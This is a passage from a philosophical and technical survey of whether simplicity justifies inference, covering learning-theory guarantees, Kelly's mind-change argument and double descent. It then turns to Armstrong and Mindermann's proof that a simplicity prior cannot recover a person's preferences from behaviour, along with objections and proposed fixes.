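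Norton objects that such a method works well only if the order of the classes matches the facts, in which case its success is due to that match and not to simplicity. Sterkenburg replies that, given a rich enough sequence of classes, the method's error approaches the lowest possible error as data accumulate, whether or not the best rule is in an early class. So the method doesn't require the world to be simple. But the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and with a limited sample the guarantee is better if a good rule is in an early class. Norton's objection therefore still has force when the sample is limited to, say, 10,000 pictures.

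### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict these guarantees. In one version, every learning method has some situations where it will probably do badly and another method would do well. In another, all methods have the same average error on unseen cases if we give equal weight to every possible way of labelling them. If 20 unseen pictures can each have one of two labels, there are about a million possible labellings, and any set of 20 predictions gets exactly 10 right on average. A method that favours simple rules does no better by this measure than one that favours complex rules. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded that for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate.

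The guarantee is compatible with the theorems because it limits only the gap between sample error and true error, so both can be high. A small class is still valuable because we can see from the sample when it has failed. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that every rule has a true error of 50%. With 1,024 rules, we can be 95% confident that none will have a sample error below about 47.8%. A class that can fit every labelling will contain a rule with a sample error of zero, but that rule will still get half of the new pictures wrong.

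Sterkenburg accepts that no argument can show that any one hypothesis class will work everywhere. He thinks a guarantee relative to our chosen class is still worth having, since we always begin an inquiry with some beliefs and want to know how to improve them. This is a reasonable defence of learning theory, but it means the theory can't supply a simplicity prior to someone who doesn't yet have a prior.

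### Small classes of convoluted rules

The margin depends on the number of rules in the class but not on what the rules are like. Fewer than 2¹¹ rules can have descriptions of 10 bits or less, so the short rules always form a small class. But if we picked 1,024 rules at random from those that take a million bits to describe, and did so before seeing the labels, the margin would also be 0.022, the same as for 1,024 short rules.

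In 1978, the computer scientist Judea Pearl linked simplicity to credibility by an argument of this kind, but added that simplicity's role was "only incidental to the analysis", since any other class of hypotheses of the same size would have given the same result. Daniel Herrmann later reinforced the point by describing "Anti-Occam" algorithms, which choose from small classes of complex hypotheses.

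Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out essential parts of the definition of an Occam algorithm, and that Anti-Occam algorithms are impossible once we restore those parts. But they defend Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, not as an epistemic justification of the razor. So even if they are right about Herrmann, they give no reason to place more credence in simpler hypotheses.

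The proof also works if we divide d unequally among the rules, as long as we fix the shares in advance. Each rule then has its own margin. We can bring simplicity back by giving larger shares to rules with shorter descriptions, so that a 10-bit rule has a margin of about 0.022 and a 1,000-bit rule a margin of about 0.187. But we could equally well give the largest shares to the longest rules on a finite list. The same freedom affects the excess-loss bounds for Solomonoff induction.

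Sterkenburg concedes that his argument justifies simple classes and not simple hypotheses, but adds that the two often go together in practice. For example, straight lines seem simpler than parabolas and also form a class with a lower VC dimension. This may help explain why a preference for simple curves has served scientists well. But if two rules in the same class fit the sample equally well, the guarantee gives us no reason to prefer the simpler one.

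### Changing one's mind as little as possible

Kelly rejects this approach because he thinks Occam's razor should help us find true theories, and accurate prediction isn't enough for that. As Sterkenburg reports, one of Kelly's complaints is that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the process that produced the data. A barometer predicts storms well, for instance, but nobody can prevent a storm by moving the needle. Kelly also thinks the case for simplicity shouldn't depend on noise in the data, as arguments about overfitting do.

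To see how his alternative works, suppose the conservationists want to know how many species of fish live in the river. Every species will eventually swim past the camera, but a rare one may take any length of time to appear. So far they have seen one species. Alice always answers with the number seen so far, while Bob says "two" because he suspects there is another.

If the river has only one species, Alice never changes her mind. Bob must eventually switch to "one", or he will be wrong forever. But a second species may appear just after he switches, and he then has to return to "two". He has now changed his mind twice, and Alice once. In general, if there are k species, Alice changes her mind at most k − 1 times, while Bob may have to do so k times. Any method that is sure to reach the truth eventually, but at some point names more species than anyone has seen, can be forced into an extra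 change of mind in the same way.

This argument does not depend on the river having few species. "One species" counts as the simpler answer because a later picture could refute it, whereas no finite number of pictures showing only one species could refute "two species".

The argument depends on comparing worst cases. If the river has 30 species and Bob guesses 30 at the start, he may never change his mind, while Alice may change hers 29 times. A biologist who knows that similar rivers have dozens of species would be foolish to answer "one" because the camera has seen only one so far. Kelly's result therefore supports trying hypotheses in a particular order, but it doesn't determine how much credence to give them. Even Shalizi, who favours Kelly's proposal, says in *Occam's Razor* that the link between simplicity and efficient inquiry isn't obviously correct.

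### The dispute over parsimony in modelling

In January 2025, Dubova and colleagues argued that modellers should stop treating parsimony as a universal guide. They distinguish parsimony by constraints (fitting fewer possible patterns) from parsimony by components (having fewer causes, variables or mechanisms). The two can conflict. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and matter, has many components, but its predictions are so precise that very few results would fit it.

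One challenge to the traditional view is double descent, in which prediction error falls, rises and then falls again as modellers add parameters. In one demonstration, researchers fitted polynomials to noisy data from a cubic curve. The cubic and the polynomial of degree 1,000 both predicted well, but the polynomial of degree 20 predicted badly. When a model has more parameters than data points, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and the usual fitting procedures tend to select those that produce smooth curves. Neural networks seem to benefit from a similar bias.

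Double descent is consistent with both Akaike's theorem and the learning-theory guarantee. The theorem's conditions fail when there are more parameters than data points, and the guarantee only sets an upper limit on error, which doesn't imply that rules from large classes must predict badly. But double descent shows that neither result explains why some of the most successful models work. It also undermines the common advice to keep the number of parameters low, since a modeller who stopped at degree 20 would have wrongly concluded that larger models were hopeless.

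Simple models still have clear successes. Dubova and colleagues report little evidence that complex models beat those with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or how children in fragile families will fare. Whether parsimony helps depends on whether the simplifying assumptions are right. We can reasonably start by assuming that an untested drug does nothing, but not that aspirin has no side effects, given what we know about how it acts on the body.

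They recommend using simple and complex models together. In one case, psychologists fitted a complex model to about 40 million decisions people had made about moral dilemmas, then used it to improve simpler theories of moral judgment. Winsberg goes further in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, arguing that scientific progress no longer requires simple theories and citing systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AlphaFold is good evidence that complex models can predict well when data are plentiful, but weaker evidence about problems with only 50 noisy observations.

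Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, ask why we should choose a single hypothesis at all. The economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to use simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Dominitz and Manski reply that scientists could instead report what each plausible hypothesis predicts. A decision maker can then rule out any action that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse.

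They are also unconvinced by Sterkenburg's argument. They grant that simplicity can be useful for comparing the computational demands of algorithms, but they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. This challenges anyone who uses Sterkenburg's guarantee to defend a simplicity prior, but not the guarantee itself, since he doesn't claim that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

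Missing data limits these arguments more directly. In a large American household survey, more than 40% of the answers about income are missing. Suppose exactly 40% of people don't answer, and half of those who do answer earn more than $50,000. The share of the whole population earning more than $50,000 could then be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rate wouldn't narrow this range. Assuming that the people who didn't answer are like those who did would give a single figure of 50%, but the simplicity of this assumption is no evidence that it is true.

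### Correct labels

The learning-theory guarantee requires the labelled cases to be independent draws from the same process that will produce the new ones. It also requires the labels to record what we want to predict. If the conservationists regularly mistake mullet for sea bass, a rule with a low true error will reproduce their mistake. More pictures labelled the same way would only make us more confident that the rule matches the conservationists' labels.

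These arguments can support a simple model for predicting whether Anna visits her father on Sundays, because we can correctly label each Sunday by whether she went. But we have no correct labels for whether she wanted to go, and what she tells him on the phone is a poor substitute if she is insincere. People's moral judgments could serve as labels, but the guarantee would then cover only agreement with those judgments. In value choice, no label could be correct or mistaken.

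Kelly's argument works without labels, but it requires observations that will eventually expose a wrong answer. Anna's visits may never show which account of her wishes is wrong.

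## Why simplicity cannot recover preferences from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find out whether Anna wants to visit her father by choosing the simplest explanation of what she does. In their paper for the 2018 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, they prove that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, and that in any reasonable programming language some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are close to the simplest possible. They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would find sensible is more complex than these.

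Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer reward functions from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that every such method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. But people also repeat the same mistakes. If Carl wants to quit smoking but lights a cigarette every morning, a method that allows only for random slips will infer that he wants to smoke. To avoid this, it would have to infer both Carl's wishes and his mistakes from the same behaviour.

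### Splitting behaviour into wishes and planning

Suppose Ben eats salad at home and cake in a shop, although he could eat either food in either place. The states are home and shop, and the actions are eating salad and eating cake. Ben's policy, π, gives an action for each state, so π(home) = salad and π(shop) = cake. As before, a reward function R scores each action in each state, here from −1 to 1, and a planner p turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and reward function are compatible with Ben's behaviour if p(R) = π.

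Most people would say that Ben wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. In this account, R assigns 1 to salad and −1 to cake in both places. The planner picks the action with the higher reward at home, but in a shop it picks cake whatever the rewards are. Together they produce salad at home and cake in the shop, so the pair is compatible with his behaviour.

The planner specifies what Ben would do with every possible reward function. Ben has only one reward function, so we see only one of the planner's outputs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows Ben's whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise. A realistic policy would cover far more than two states, but once the observer knows it, further experiments on Ben can add no information.

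### Every reward function fits every policy

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π (Theorem 1 in the paper). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π by definition.

The other half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Ben's behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that never produce his policy.

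This example is small enough that we can count the possibilities. There are four combinations of place and food, so if rewards can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. There are also four possible policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners, or about 6 × 10⁴⁸. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners return Ben's actual policy. If we gave all planners equal credence, every reward function would have a likelihood of 1/4, and watching Ben would not change our beliefs about what he wants.

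In general, the likelihood of a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is undefined until we choose P(p), the prior over planners. Since p(R) either is π or isn't, the likelihood is just the total prior weight of the planners that turn R into π.

Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine a reward function, but the ambiguities they knew about were less troubling. Some make no difference to what Ben should do, such as adding the same number to every reward. Others could be resolved by observing more choices. If Ben always chose what he liked best, we could find out how he ranks soup by offering it to him. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 would remain even if we had seen him choose from every possible menu.

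A similar ambiguity in physics causes little trouble. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post by one of the paper's authors, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but we could use either to calculate an orbit. Two accounts of what someone wants can also predict the same behaviour, but anyone who wants to help that person would act differently depending on which account they accepted. A commenter on the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. One account is that the person would like to drink less coffee but can't manage without it, while another is that the person is making a mistake by never trying heroin.

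### How badly a helper could do

Suppose a machine chooses Ben's dinner without knowing anything about his reward function. Its regret is the reward Ben loses compared with the best choice. If salad is worth 1 to him and cake −1, serving cake gives a regret of 2, the largest possible. If the values are reversed, serving salad gives the same regret.

The machine could serve salad with probability q and cake otherwise. Its expected regret is then 2(1 − q) if Ben prefers salad and 2q if he prefers cake. These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. Tossing a fair coin guarantees an expected regret of at most 1, and no method can guarantee less.

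Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove the general result. They consider a machine that sees its rewards only through a channel that may distort them in any way. For each possible reward function, there is a reversed one that turns high rewards into low ones, along with a different distortion that makes the machine see exactly the same thing. The machine therefore acts the same way in both cases. Its regrets in the two cases add up to the difference between the best and worst possible totals, so the larger regret is at least half of that difference. Written for a policy π that the machine might follow, the bound is

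max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to preferences, with the unknown planner replacing the unknown distortion. In one of the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the reviewer says this part of the paper contains little that is new and that the main contribution is the result about simplicity.

The bound concerns the worst case, so a machine with a good prior might still do well on average. The bound also assumes that every reward function and every distortion is possible. A simplicity prior is an obvious way to drop that assumption, because it would assign low probability to contrived reward functions and planners.

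### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that give no credible account of what a person wants, known as degenerate pairs.

One explanation of Ben's behaviour combines an indifferent planner, which returns his policy whatever reward function it receives, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, Ben wants nothing and eats only out of habit.

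Another explanation of Ben's behaviour combines a greedy planner with a reward for doing whatever Ben does. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function, R_π, gives 1 to the action in Ben's policy and 0 to any other. On this account, Ben wants salad at home and cake in shops, and he never makes a mistake.

The remaining pair reverses both parts of the greedy one. Its anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its reward function, −R_π, gives −1 to whatever Ben does and 0 to anything else, which implies that Ben always eats the meal he least prefers.

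The table compares these pairs with the tempted Ben we started with.

| Account | Salad at home | Cake at home | Salad in shop | Cake in shop | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Highest reward at home, cake in shops |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Salad at home, cake in shops |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest reward |

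All four planners produce the same meals, but a helper would act very differently depending on which one they believed. A helper who thinks Ben is tempted should steer him away from cake shops. One who accepts the greedy account should leave him alone, and one who accepts the anti-greedy account should swap every meal he chooses. If Ben is indifferent, nothing the helper does matters to him.

The ambiguity also arises with more plausible accounts. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result about two ordinary kinds of people. In their model, users repeatedly choose between options that succeed or fail, and learn from the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but a biased user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. The option seems to this user to succeed 70% of the time, so they choose exactly as an unbiased user would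 if it really did. An observer who sees only the choices can never tell these two users apart, so the observer's initial odds between them never change.

Biechy and colleagues' observer doesn't know how often the options succeed, and can detect some other biases by making an option fail. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer would learn nothing from such interventions, because it already knows Ben's policy, which includes how he would respond to them.

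### Why the degenerate pairs are short

To apply Occam's razor, we can give each pair of planner and reward function a lower prior probability the higher its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. A simplicity prior often overcomes no-free-lunch results, so we might expect this one to favour the sensible account.

A simplicity prior doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs of planner and reward function. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. And we can build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few short instructions, so it is at most slightly more complex than the policy.

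The proof makes this precise with six basic operations:

1. Run a planner on a reward function to get a policy.
2. Turn a policy into the planner that always returns it.
3. Turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 for anything else.
4. Add the zero reward function to a planner.
5. Add the greedy planner to a reward function.
6. Reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function.

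We can turn any compatible pair into the indifferent one with operations 1, 2 and 4, and into the greedy one with operations 1, 3 and 5. Applying operation 6 to the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy one. For example, if we start with the tempted Ben, operation 1 gives the policy of salad at home and cake in shops. Operation 3 turns this policy into the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 in the table, and operation 5 adds the greedy planner.

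Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if each of these three sequences, and operation 6 alone, adds at most c bits to the complexity of any pair. A language is reasonable if this holds for a value of c that seems intuitively low. Most programming languages should qualify, since each operation is easy to write. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions. The whole result fails in some contrived languages, such as one that encodes the sensible pair as "0" and makes every other pair extremely long. Solomonoff induction depends on the choice of machine in the same way.

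To finish the proof, let K be the complexity of the simplest compatible pair. Applying the operations to that pair gives each of the three degenerate pairs with a complexity of at most K + c, which is within c bits of the minimum. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, which gives an earlier, less formal version of the proof, notes that c doesn't depend on the person's planner or reward function. It is therefore no larger for somebody with a very complicated life than for Ben.

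A difference of c bits could still matter a great deal under a prior that halves a pair's probability with each extra bit. Suppose the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 200, so the degenerate pairs take at most 10,200. If the sensible pair is the simplest, it could be up to 2²⁰⁰ times as probable as any of them. If the sensible pair takes 11,000 bits, each degenerate pair is at least 2⁸⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. The proof is consistent with both possibilities. Skalse and Abate state the result carefully, saying that learning planners and rewards together, with a bias towards joint simplicity, will always admit degenerate solutions. To show that a simplicity prior makes these solutions more probable than the sensible pair, we also need to know how complex the sensible pair is.

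### Other ways to measure simplicity

Program length ignores running time, which might favour the greedy pair. To find the action with a reward of 1, the greedy planner has to run Ben's policy once for every available action. The indifferent planner runs the policy only once and ignores the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest pairs if we add running time, or its logarithm, to program length. The greedy pair does too if its planner can read the program for the reward function, because the planner can then recognise the policy inside that program and run it directly.

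It also doesn't help to limit the complexity of only one part of the pair, because the zero reward function is as simple as a reward function can be, and the greedy planner is very simple too. If we require the two parts to be about equally complex, we exclude all three degenerate pairs, but we can mix those pairs to get new degenerate ones. For example, Ben could be indifferent at home and greedy in shops.

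In an introduction to Armstrong's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to all the techniques machine learning researchers use to keep models simple. He still thinks it suggests that those techniques would also be insufficient.

### Reversing both signs

Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, another problem would remain. For any planner p, we can define a reversed planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative:

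−p(R) = p(−R)

If we reverse both the planner and the reward function, the two changes cancel out:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair is therefore compatible whenever the original pair is. Operation 6 turns each pair into the other, so their complexities differ by at most c bits in a c-reasonable language.

If we reverse the account in which Ben is tempted, he values cake at 1 and salad at −1 everywhere. At home, his planner picks the action with the lower reward, so he eats salad. In a shop, it still picks cake whatever the rewards are. A helper who accepted this account would bring cake to Ben's house. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the general possibility that people act anti-rationally, minimising the satisfaction of their preferences, and agree that preferring simpler models can't rule it out.

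This result doesn't depend on any claim about how complex the sensible pair is. It allows a small difference in length, which could still strongly favour one account, but it doesn't determine which account is shorter. That might depend on something as trivial as whether a language has a shorter command for finding the largest number in a list than for finding the smallest. As with the two accounts of Anna, observing more behaviour couldn't correct a bad choice.

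### Is the sensible account more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't try to prove, that the sensible planner and reward function are not close to the minimum complexity. By "sensible" they mean in line with human judgments about who is being rational, and they think anyone who could define this formally would probably have solved the whole problem.

The version that NeurIPS sent to reviewers made a formal assumption of this kind. One reviewer called it strong and unjustified, and noted that it became stronger as the constant grew, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. The later version presents the claim as an informal conjecture with three supporting arguments.

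Armstrong and Mindermann begin with how detailed an account of human irrationality has to be. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. This is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. An accurate planner has to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Together with the reward function, the planner also determines how much regret each choice involves. Armstrong and Mindermann compare calling a choice irrational, which people find easy, to social skills, which also feel simple but are very hard to program.

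This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, because it already specifies what each person would pay in every situation. The conjecture holds only if the sensible pair contains a lot of information that the policy doesn't. In Ben's case, the policy specifies that he eats cake in shops, but not whether this is a mistake, or how bad a mistake.

The argument from contingency addresses this gap. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments of rationality vary for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being judged. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. People within one culture disagreed about which answer was rational in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard rule of rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.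 The order of questions can also affect what people say about their own values. So a particular division of Ben's behaviour into wishes and mistakes also contains information about the person who made it, and perhaps about how they were asked.

This is the best of the three arguments, but it doesn't establish how much extra information there is. Picking one of 1,000 possible standards of rationality takes only about 10 bits, which could easily be less than c. To exceed a constant of 200 bits, the sensible account would have to contain answers to more than 200 independent yes-or-no questions that the policy leaves open. That seems likely given how many biases psychologists have described and how many situations each one affects, though nobody has counted.

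Finally, people have been trying to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that extracts someone's wishes from their behaviour. The most explicit proposal, revealed preference, comes from economics and assumes that people choose what they prefer. This often works as an approximation, but it treats every failure to reach a goal as a sign that the person didn't want to reach it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the long search as indicative but not proof. The search is fairly weak evidence, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job, and a short one might exist that nobody has thought of.

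*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, another online post, states the conjecture more briefly: a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy. A commenter doubts this because we usually describe people's beliefs and preferences by leaving out most of the details of what they do. The reply is that "people are always fully rational and do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases. The commenter is right about everyday descriptions, but a compatible pair has to reproduce the policy exactly, so it can't leave out those details.

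### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

David Hume argued that we can't conclude how things ought to be from how they are without a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann see Theorem 1 as an instance of this, where behaviour corresponds to how things are and the reward function to how they ought to be.

The comparison isn't exact, since what Ben wants is itself a fact about him. It fits the planner better, because calling the cake a mistake means that Ben ought to have chosen differently, given what he wants. We can't tell from his list of meals which of his choices were mistakes in this sense.

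People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Theorem 1 applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. For example, we might assume that what Ben eats at home reflects his wishes better than what he eats in front of a display of cakes. Someone who assumed that Ben eats what he likes in shops, and eats salad at home out of guilt, would conclude from the same meals that he wants cake.

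## Objections to the preference result, and what would fix preferences

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, if it worked, would also show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of nature. He added that the sensible account of a person might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, in which case a simplicity prior would favour it. Armstrong defended the paper in the comments.

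### Laws of nature and initial conditions

Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy by combining a planner with a reward function. If L is the laws, C the initial conditions and E everything that happens, then L(C) = E. Kokotajlo points out that this equation has degenerate solutions too. In one, the initial conditions are empty and the only law is that E happens. In another, the initial conditions contain all of E and the laws do nothing. We can build both from E with a few instructions, so neither is much longer than the shortest solution.

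The reasons for thinking that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones also seem to apply to the laws of physics. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that the list of events doesn't, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws.

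A commenter replied that we don't need to separate laws from conditions to predict events, just as we don't need to separate wishes from planning to predict behaviour. Kokotajlo answered that we also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether anyone would have launched a missile if we had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the only law is that E happens, then E happens whatever the conditions are, so posting the codes looks harmless. The commenter then suggested that a sequence predictor could answer the question without any laws if we added a video of someone posting the codes to the data so far and had it predict what comes next.

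A better reply to the analogy is that the same laws act on many different conditions, and we can observe both the conditions and the results. Gravity acts on apples, moons and comets, so we can test a law learned from some of them on the others. But Ben's planner has only acted on one reward function, which nobody has observed directly.

### Whether the sensible account is the shortest

The proof doesn't rule out what Kokotajlo calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the sensible pair of planner and reward function is the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. If the hypothesis is true, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because the shortest way to build them would be to generate the policy from the sensible pair and repackage it.

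Kokotajlo also denies that an account must be longer because it contains more information than the policy. For example, the shortest description of the first million powers of two is roughly "start with 2 and keep doubling". From that description, we can also work out what we would get by starting from 3 instead, which the list doesn't include. This extra information adds no length, because we already needed the doubling rule to describe the list.

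Armstrong answered with an analogy about compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second one. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the second file has to be larger. Similarly, the sensible account gives us both the policy and the size of every mistake the person makes. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what is in dispute. If his hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the person's wishes and mistakes, so including them in the output adds almost nothing to its length. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but said there would then have to be a simple way to calculate people's mistakes from their behaviour, and nobody has found one.

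Kokotajlo is right that the paper leaves his hypothesis open, but the hypothesis is a strong claim about how people work. One commenter would be astonished if people had a reward function that drove everything they did. If they don't, the shortest program for their behaviour probably describes a mixture of habits, drives and reflexes that doesn't divide neatly into wishes and planning. Kokotajlo largely agrees. He expects better theories of the brain to posit many components, and we would then have to debate which of them a helper should serve and which it should improve on. He therefore suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient after all.

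They also disagreed about how much small differences in length matter. A commenter argued that many accounts are about as complex as the right one, so the right one is unlikely to be the very simplest. If there were 1,000 such accounts and no reason to favour any of them, the right one would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that similar complexity isn't equal complexity. Adding a pointless twist to a theory makes it only slightly longer, but a search that starts with the shortest theories will still reach the original first. This is a good answer when the rivals are modifications of the sensible account, but it doesn't help with rivals that we can describe without referring to that account.

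Kokotajlo gives an example in which simplicity does seem to reveal what someone wants. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives publicly and chooses ineffective charities. We could say that he wants to help and add a separate excuse for each of these facts. Or we could say that he wants his friends to think he cares, which explains all of them. Most of us would find the second account more plausible, and its simplicity seems to be part of the reason. But both accounts assume that the man pursues an ordinary human goal fairly competently. Without that assumption, we also have to consider the account on which he wants to make exactly the donations he makes.

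### Ruling out bad accounts one at a time

We might try to exclude the degenerate pairs by hand. Armstrong says that two bits of information would be enough to rule out all three, but that other accounts almost as bad would take their place. If we forbid reward functions that are zero everywhere, we could still describe Ben as indifferent to everything except one lunch in March. If we forbid perfect rationality, we could describe him as perfectly rational except at that lunch. We could forbid these accounts too, but Armstrong expects that excluding every bad account would in effect require us to write down the sensible one ourselves.

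Kokotajlo has a harder time answering the account with both signs reversed, on which Ben wants the opposite of what we think he wants and plans to avoid getting it. He can't dismiss it as the sensible account with something added, because each is an equally small modification of the other. He replies that we can add a double negation to a theory in any field, so if this were a problem, Occam's razor would be useless everywhere.

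Physics has harmless cases of this kind. The electric force between two particles depends on the product of their charges, so we could call electrons positive and protons negative without changing any force. We don't need Occam's razor to choose between these descriptions, because nothing depends on the choice. But the choice matters for preferences, since anyone who cooks for Ben needs to know whether he wants salad or wants to avoid it.

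Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random is enough to settle the sign of their preferences. This assumption is hard to doubt, but it concerns how wishes relate to behaviour, and it doesn't follow from the behaviour or from the length of a program.

### When the prior decides what to do

Armstrong's example of the angels suggests that facts and values differ. Physicists can use either of two theories that make the same predictions, but someone helping Ben has to choose between accounts of what he wants.

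Suppose a helper considers only two accounts. With probability q, Ben is tempted by cake and would be better off without it, so replacing his cake in a shop with salad raises his reward from −1 to 1. With probability 1 − q, the greedy account is correct, and the same swap lowers his reward from 1 to 0. If we take these numbers at face value, the expected gain from replacing the cake is

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

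The helper should therefore intervene if q is more than 1/3. If the two accounts have equally long programs, a prior that halves with each extra bit makes q equal to 1/2, so the helper takes the cake away. If the tempted account is two bits longer, q is 1/5, and the helper leaves Ben alone. Ben's meals will never change q, so a difference of two bits, which could easily come from the choice of programming language, determines what the helper does for the rest of Ben's life.

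Factual theories can also support different actions while fitting all the evidence so far. Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a drug recover more often. The drug may help, or doctors may prescribe it mostly to patients who are less ill. Both explanations fit the records, but only the first supports prescribing the drug to everyone. A trial that assigned the drug at random would distinguish them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar problem, in which an agent's past behaviour only partly determines its model of the world, so an observer may be unable to predict what it will do once conditions change. That observer can still learn more by watching the agent under the new conditions, whereas further observation would not help the observer that Armstrong and Mindermann imagine, because it already knows what Ben would do in every situation.

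Some factual questions are closer to Ben's case. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that someone who cares about angels might act differently depending on whether they believe that angels push the particles. That belief would depend entirely on their prior, and they would even pay to stop anyone from changing it. For a less fanciful example, suppose two theories agree about everything lobsters do and everything that happens in their nerves, but disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. A cook who cares about pain has to choose between the theories without any observation to help.

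So Armstrong's asymmetry separates questions where our decisions depend only on what we could observe from questions where they also depend on something we couldn't, which isn't quite the line between facts and values. Most questions in physics are of the first kind. Questions about how to help someone, when we have only their behaviour to go on, are nearly always of the second.

### Assuming that people are noisily rational

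Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. They hope that a few modest normative assumptions would let us infer the rest from data. The most common in practice is noisy rationality, on which people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes slip, and bad slips are rarer than small ones. For a single choice, the formula is

P(action) ∝ e^(η × reward)

where η measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If Ben chooses cake over salad 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, so the difference in reward is ln 9 / η, or about 2.2 / η.

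We therefore learn the difference only if we know η. If η is 1, cake is better by 2.2 units, and if η is 2, it is better by 1.1. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this ambiguity in competitive games and shows that we can recover both the rewards and the players' rationality if we fix the overall scale of the rewards by convention. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N observations. Reversing the signs of both η and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so only the assumption that η is positive rules out the reversed rewards.

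If Ben really is tempted, this formula would give the wrong answer about his cake, as it would about Carl's daily cigarette, and more data would only make us more confident in that answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

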